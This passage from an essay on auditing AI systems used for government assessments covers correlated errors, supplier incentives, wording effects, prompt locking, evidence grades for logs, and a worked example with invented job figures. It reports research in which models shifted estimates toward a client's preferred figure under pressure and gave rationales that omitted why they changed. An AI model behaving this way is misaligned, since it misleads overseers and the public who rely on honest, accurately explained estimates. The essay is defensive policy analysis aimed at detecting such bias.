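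Rerunning one model many times doesn't help with shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares four GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, six of which all four got wrong. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, each tended to do so with high confidence. The sample is too small to show that such agreement is more than chance.

An audit office could choose suppliers by measured differences between their models, not only by brand name. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. They used a file-compression program to estimate how much any two models' texts had in common, since texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. They corrected for the mix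 of characters by repeating the test on scrambled text. On ten unrelated sets of questions, the most different pairs of models shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors in this way. The relationship between compression-based similarity and shared errors was modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of dissimilar models gives better answers.

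### Rules that act on the supplier

Cooling-off periods stop an auditor from softening a report in the hope of a job. A model can't take a job, and in Wang's experiment hints about promotions and job offers made models more guarded. But a government could hire the people who write a model's instructions, adjust it for a client or decide which version to supply, and the supplier could hire the ministry officials who manage the contract. A cooling-off rule should cover moves in both directions, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors.

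The rule that someone other than the assessed body chooses the assessor carries over almost unchanged, because an AI supplier wants the next contract as much as an audit firm does. If assessors are chosen at random, a supplier can't win more assessments by pleasing the ministry. But the supplier may also sell the ministry an email assistant and programming tools, and the ministry could reward a favourable estimate by buying more of those. Random selection is therefore weak without a limit on the other services a supplier can sell to the ministry.

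If parliament pays a flat fee from a common fund, the ministry can't withhold payment. But flat fees give assessors less reason to do careful work, as Lucas pointed out for credit ratings, and Bolton and colleagues did too. An AI supplier can save money without the government noticing by substituting a cheaper model or giving the system less time to reason, so the contract should name the model version and its settings and say what happens when the version changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and the same rule would suit a test of how an AI assessor responds to pressure.

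Publication rules like the GAO's stop an agency from withholding a report. For AI assessment, they need to require publication of every run, including trial runs, because an extra opinion costs so little. Suppose a system's estimates average 40,000 jobs, with a standard deviation of 5,000 between runs. A ministry that runs the system 100 times and publishes only the highest estimate will on average publish about 52,500, even though no supplier or official has altered anything.

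Liability is the hardest protection to transfer. Rating agencies defeated many lawsuits because investors couldn't show that the agency disbelieved its own rating, and a model has no belief for a court to examine. A supplier could still make promises that can be checked against records, such as running the agreed version, adding no hidden instructions and keeping the logs. Proving that it broke one of those promises would be much easier than proving that the estimate of 55,000 jobs was dishonest. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require explicit AI-risk insurance from the advanced AI developers they buy from. Insurers would then have a reason to care about the supplier's conduct, as in Ronen's plan for auditors.

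### Rerunning, rewording and locking

An audit office can use paired prompts to measure directly whether a model's answers lean one way, but it has to separate that lean from ordinary variation between runs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) offer a template in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They asked seven models for advice on medical, financial, legal and career decisions, using two versions of each question. One version described an option as having, say, a 60% chance of success, and the other described it as having a 40% chance of not succeeding.

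The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases flipped between "yes" and "no". For three of the models, the researchers also repeated each version of a smaller set of questions three times. Answers differed substantially more between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording, so the wording itself affected the answers. Putting every probability into one standard form reduced the changes between wordings from 34.20% to 6.68%.

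Other rewordings have had larger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt without changing its logical meaning raised the share of answers choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. A ministry that can choose between "half the trainees found work" and "half the trainees are still unemployed" could therefore influence an estimate without saying anything false. The audit office should write the evidence summary itself, in a standard form, and vary the wording only to test whether it changes the estimate.

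Locking the instructions keeps anyone from changing them after seeing a result. The office can write them down and publish a fingerprint of the text (a short code that changes if any character changes) before the first run. When it later releases the instructions, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This works only if the author hasn't already tried several versions on the data and picked a favourite, which is why the ministry shouldn't write the instructions.

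Ghanem and Al-Bander give ordinary provider logs an evidence grade of 1, because the operator or the supplier could rewrite them. Signed records reach grade 2 if outsiders hold copies of the log's fingerprints. Grade 3 requires special hardware that proves which program produced each record. A genuine record can still be incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. A ministry might hand over an unaltered file that lists only the trainees who finished the course, and checking its signature would not reveal the omission.

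### No assessor to resign or testify

An accountant can resign from an engagement that would mislead people, and the resignation may warn others. An AI system can refuse a request, as the coding agents did when researchers asked them directly for significant results, but the ministry can reword the request and run it again a minute later. Nobody outside the ministry will know about the refusal unless the log records it, so the published report should include the number of refusals.

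Human assessors can also describe what happened to them, as Eric Kolchinsky of Moody's did at the financial crisis inquiry. If an inquiry asks a model why it revised an estimate last spring, the model writes a new explanation rather than recalling what happened. The explanation it wrote at the time isn't reliable either, since most of the rationales in Wang's experiment didn't mention the person whose objection had prompted the change.

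Logs can replace part of this testimony. They record what an official typed, but not what a minister told the supplier's chief executive in private or why an engineer retrained the model. Learning about those events depends on people who witnessed them, so the government should protect suppliers' staff and its own officials when they talk to the audit office. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person with authority to withhold the opinion to sign each audit, and they bar AI systems from issuing it. This restores a person who can refuse to sign, resign and answer questions under oath, but only if that person has time to examine the work.

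### Assessing the 100,000 jobs

Suppose parliament's audit office, rather than the ministry, commissions the assessment of the training programme. All figures below are invented. The programme trained 200,000 people, and half had jobs a year later. Case files exist for the trainees and for similar people who never enrolled, but many entries are ambiguous, and the office has legal permission to match only a sample to payroll records.

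1. The office fixes the question, which is how many more trainees were in paid work after twelve months than would have been without the course. It also defines paid work and the rule for choosing similar people, and it checks that the ministry's file includes the trainees who dropped out.
2. It writes the instructions, publishes their fingerprint and deposits the text with the clerk of parliament.
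3. It draws two suppliers at random from an approved list, excluding any that runs the ministry's database and any pair that uses the same model family. To join the list, a supplier's model has to pass a pressure test like Wang's.
4. Each system assesses the same files 100 times under each of three wordings. The neutral one names no expected result, the hopeful one mentions the minister's 100,000 jobs, and the sceptical one says that critics put the figure at 10,000.
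5. The office matches a random sample of files to payroll records after the suppliers have submitted their work.

| Average estimate of jobs the programme caused (invented) | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 43,000 | 41,000 |
| Hopeful wording | 49,000 | 42,000 |
| Sceptical wording | 41,000 | 40,000 |
| Change caused by the hopeful wording | +6,000 | +1,000 |
| Change caused by the sceptical wording | −2,000 | −1,000 |

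If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5,000 jobs, an average over 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 500, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 700. Chance would seldom produce a difference of more than 1,400. Supplier A's estimates therefore shift by about 6,000 jobs toward the minister's claim when the prompt mentions it, and by a smaller amount toward the critics. Supplier B's changes are small enough to be chance. The office publishes the neutral estimates with these shifts beside them. Suppliers can see the prompts and might train their systems to ignore a familiar sentence, so the office should change the hopeful and sceptical phrases each time.

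The backcheck is meant to find bias that appears under every wording, which would otherwise go undetected. The office matches 1,000 files of people who never enrolled against payroll records. Supplier A's system had recorded 22 people with jobs as out of work and 7 people without jobs as employed, so it undercounted employment in this group by 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. Scaled to 200,000 trainees, this overstates the programme's effect by 3,000 jobs, while chance would rarely produce an error of more than about 2,100. The trainees' files show no such bias. After correction, supplier A's estimate is 40,000. Supplier B's files show no bias in either group, and its estimate remains 41,000.

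The two figures agree, but if the systems' errors are as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, the pair counts as about 1.4 independent assessors. The payroll match is stronger evidence because it used no language model, but it tests only whether the systems recorded people's jobs correctly. If the people who never enrolled were less keen to work than the trainees, both suppliers' figures and the payroll match would overstate the programme's effect. The office should therefore report about 40,000 jobs and keep the wide range of 25,000 to 55,000.

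The backcheck also affects whether a supplier profits from shading its work. As with a rating agency, shading pays when the gain *G* exceeds the chance of exposure *p* multiplied by the loss *L*. Suppose pleasing the ministry is worth $400,000 in expected business, removal from the approved list after exposure would cost the supplier $4 million, and a backcheck exposes a shaded report four times in five. The expected loss is then $3.2 million, so shading does not pay.

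| Share of reports that the office backchecks | Chance of exposure | Expected loss from shading | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | $160,000 | Yes |
| 12.5% | 10% | $400,000 | Break-even |
| 20% | 16% | $640,000 | No |

The office can reach the same result by reducing *G*. If random selection and a limit on other sales cut the value of pleasing the ministry to $100,000, backchecking about 3% of reports is enough. Backchecking doesn't work, however often it is done, for the parts of the job that payroll records can't test, such as the choice of comparison group, so the office makes those choices itself in the first step.

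The ministry may object when it sees the draft. Wang advises letting a model revise a delegated judgement only in response to new evidence, and deciding in advance who may challenge it. Under that rule, the ministry could submit missing files and the office would rerun the whole assessment, but an official's opinion that 40,000 looks too low would go into the report as a comment.

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the design would score 3 for control and payment and 2 for evidence if the log is signed and outsiders hold its fingerprints. The suppliers could still add hidden instructions that the office's lock doesn't cover. Hardware that proves which program ran could detect this. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the purely mathematical alternative is not ready for the largest models.

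### Secrecy, abolition and indifference

Some assessments can't be public. A defence ministry won't release a forecast of an adversary's missile production, and case files contain personal data. The office can still publish the fingerprint of its instructions without the instructions, show everything to a parliamentary committee in private and release the text years later. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest keeping tamper-proof records only of what the conclusion depends on, since more durable records also mean more stored personal data. Secrecy weakens the draw and the backcheck more, because few suppliers may have security clearance and there is no equivalent of a payroll record for checking a missile forecast. For secret forecasts, the remaining protections are the rewording test and a committee whose members can read the log, and the public has to take both on trust.

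A government can also abolish the audit office, cut its budget or replace its head. Hungary cut off its fiscal council's funding after the council criticised the budget, and long terms for the head of the GAO didn't prevent a fight over the vacancy. No technical design can stop a determined majority from doing these things. But abolition is less effective if others can rerun the assessment. If the office has already published its instructions and placed the data with researchers, a university could run next year's assessment without it. This requires the same model to remain available, and suppliers retire old versions. Models that anyone can download avoid that problem, but the two downloadable families in Wang's experiment, Gemma and Qwen, were among the most susceptible to pressure.

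The minister may ignore the 40,000 figure and keep saying that 100,000 trainees found work, which is true. None of the protections makes a client act on an honest report, but they can ensure that parliament has the figure before it votes, and parliament could require the minister to respond to it in writing. The Gujarat experiment suggests that consequences matter too, because honest audits cut pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator's penalties were severe. Parliament could likewise tie the programme's next budget to the audited number of jobs. The ministry would then have more to gain from a flattering estimate, which raises *G*, so the office would have to backcheck more reports.
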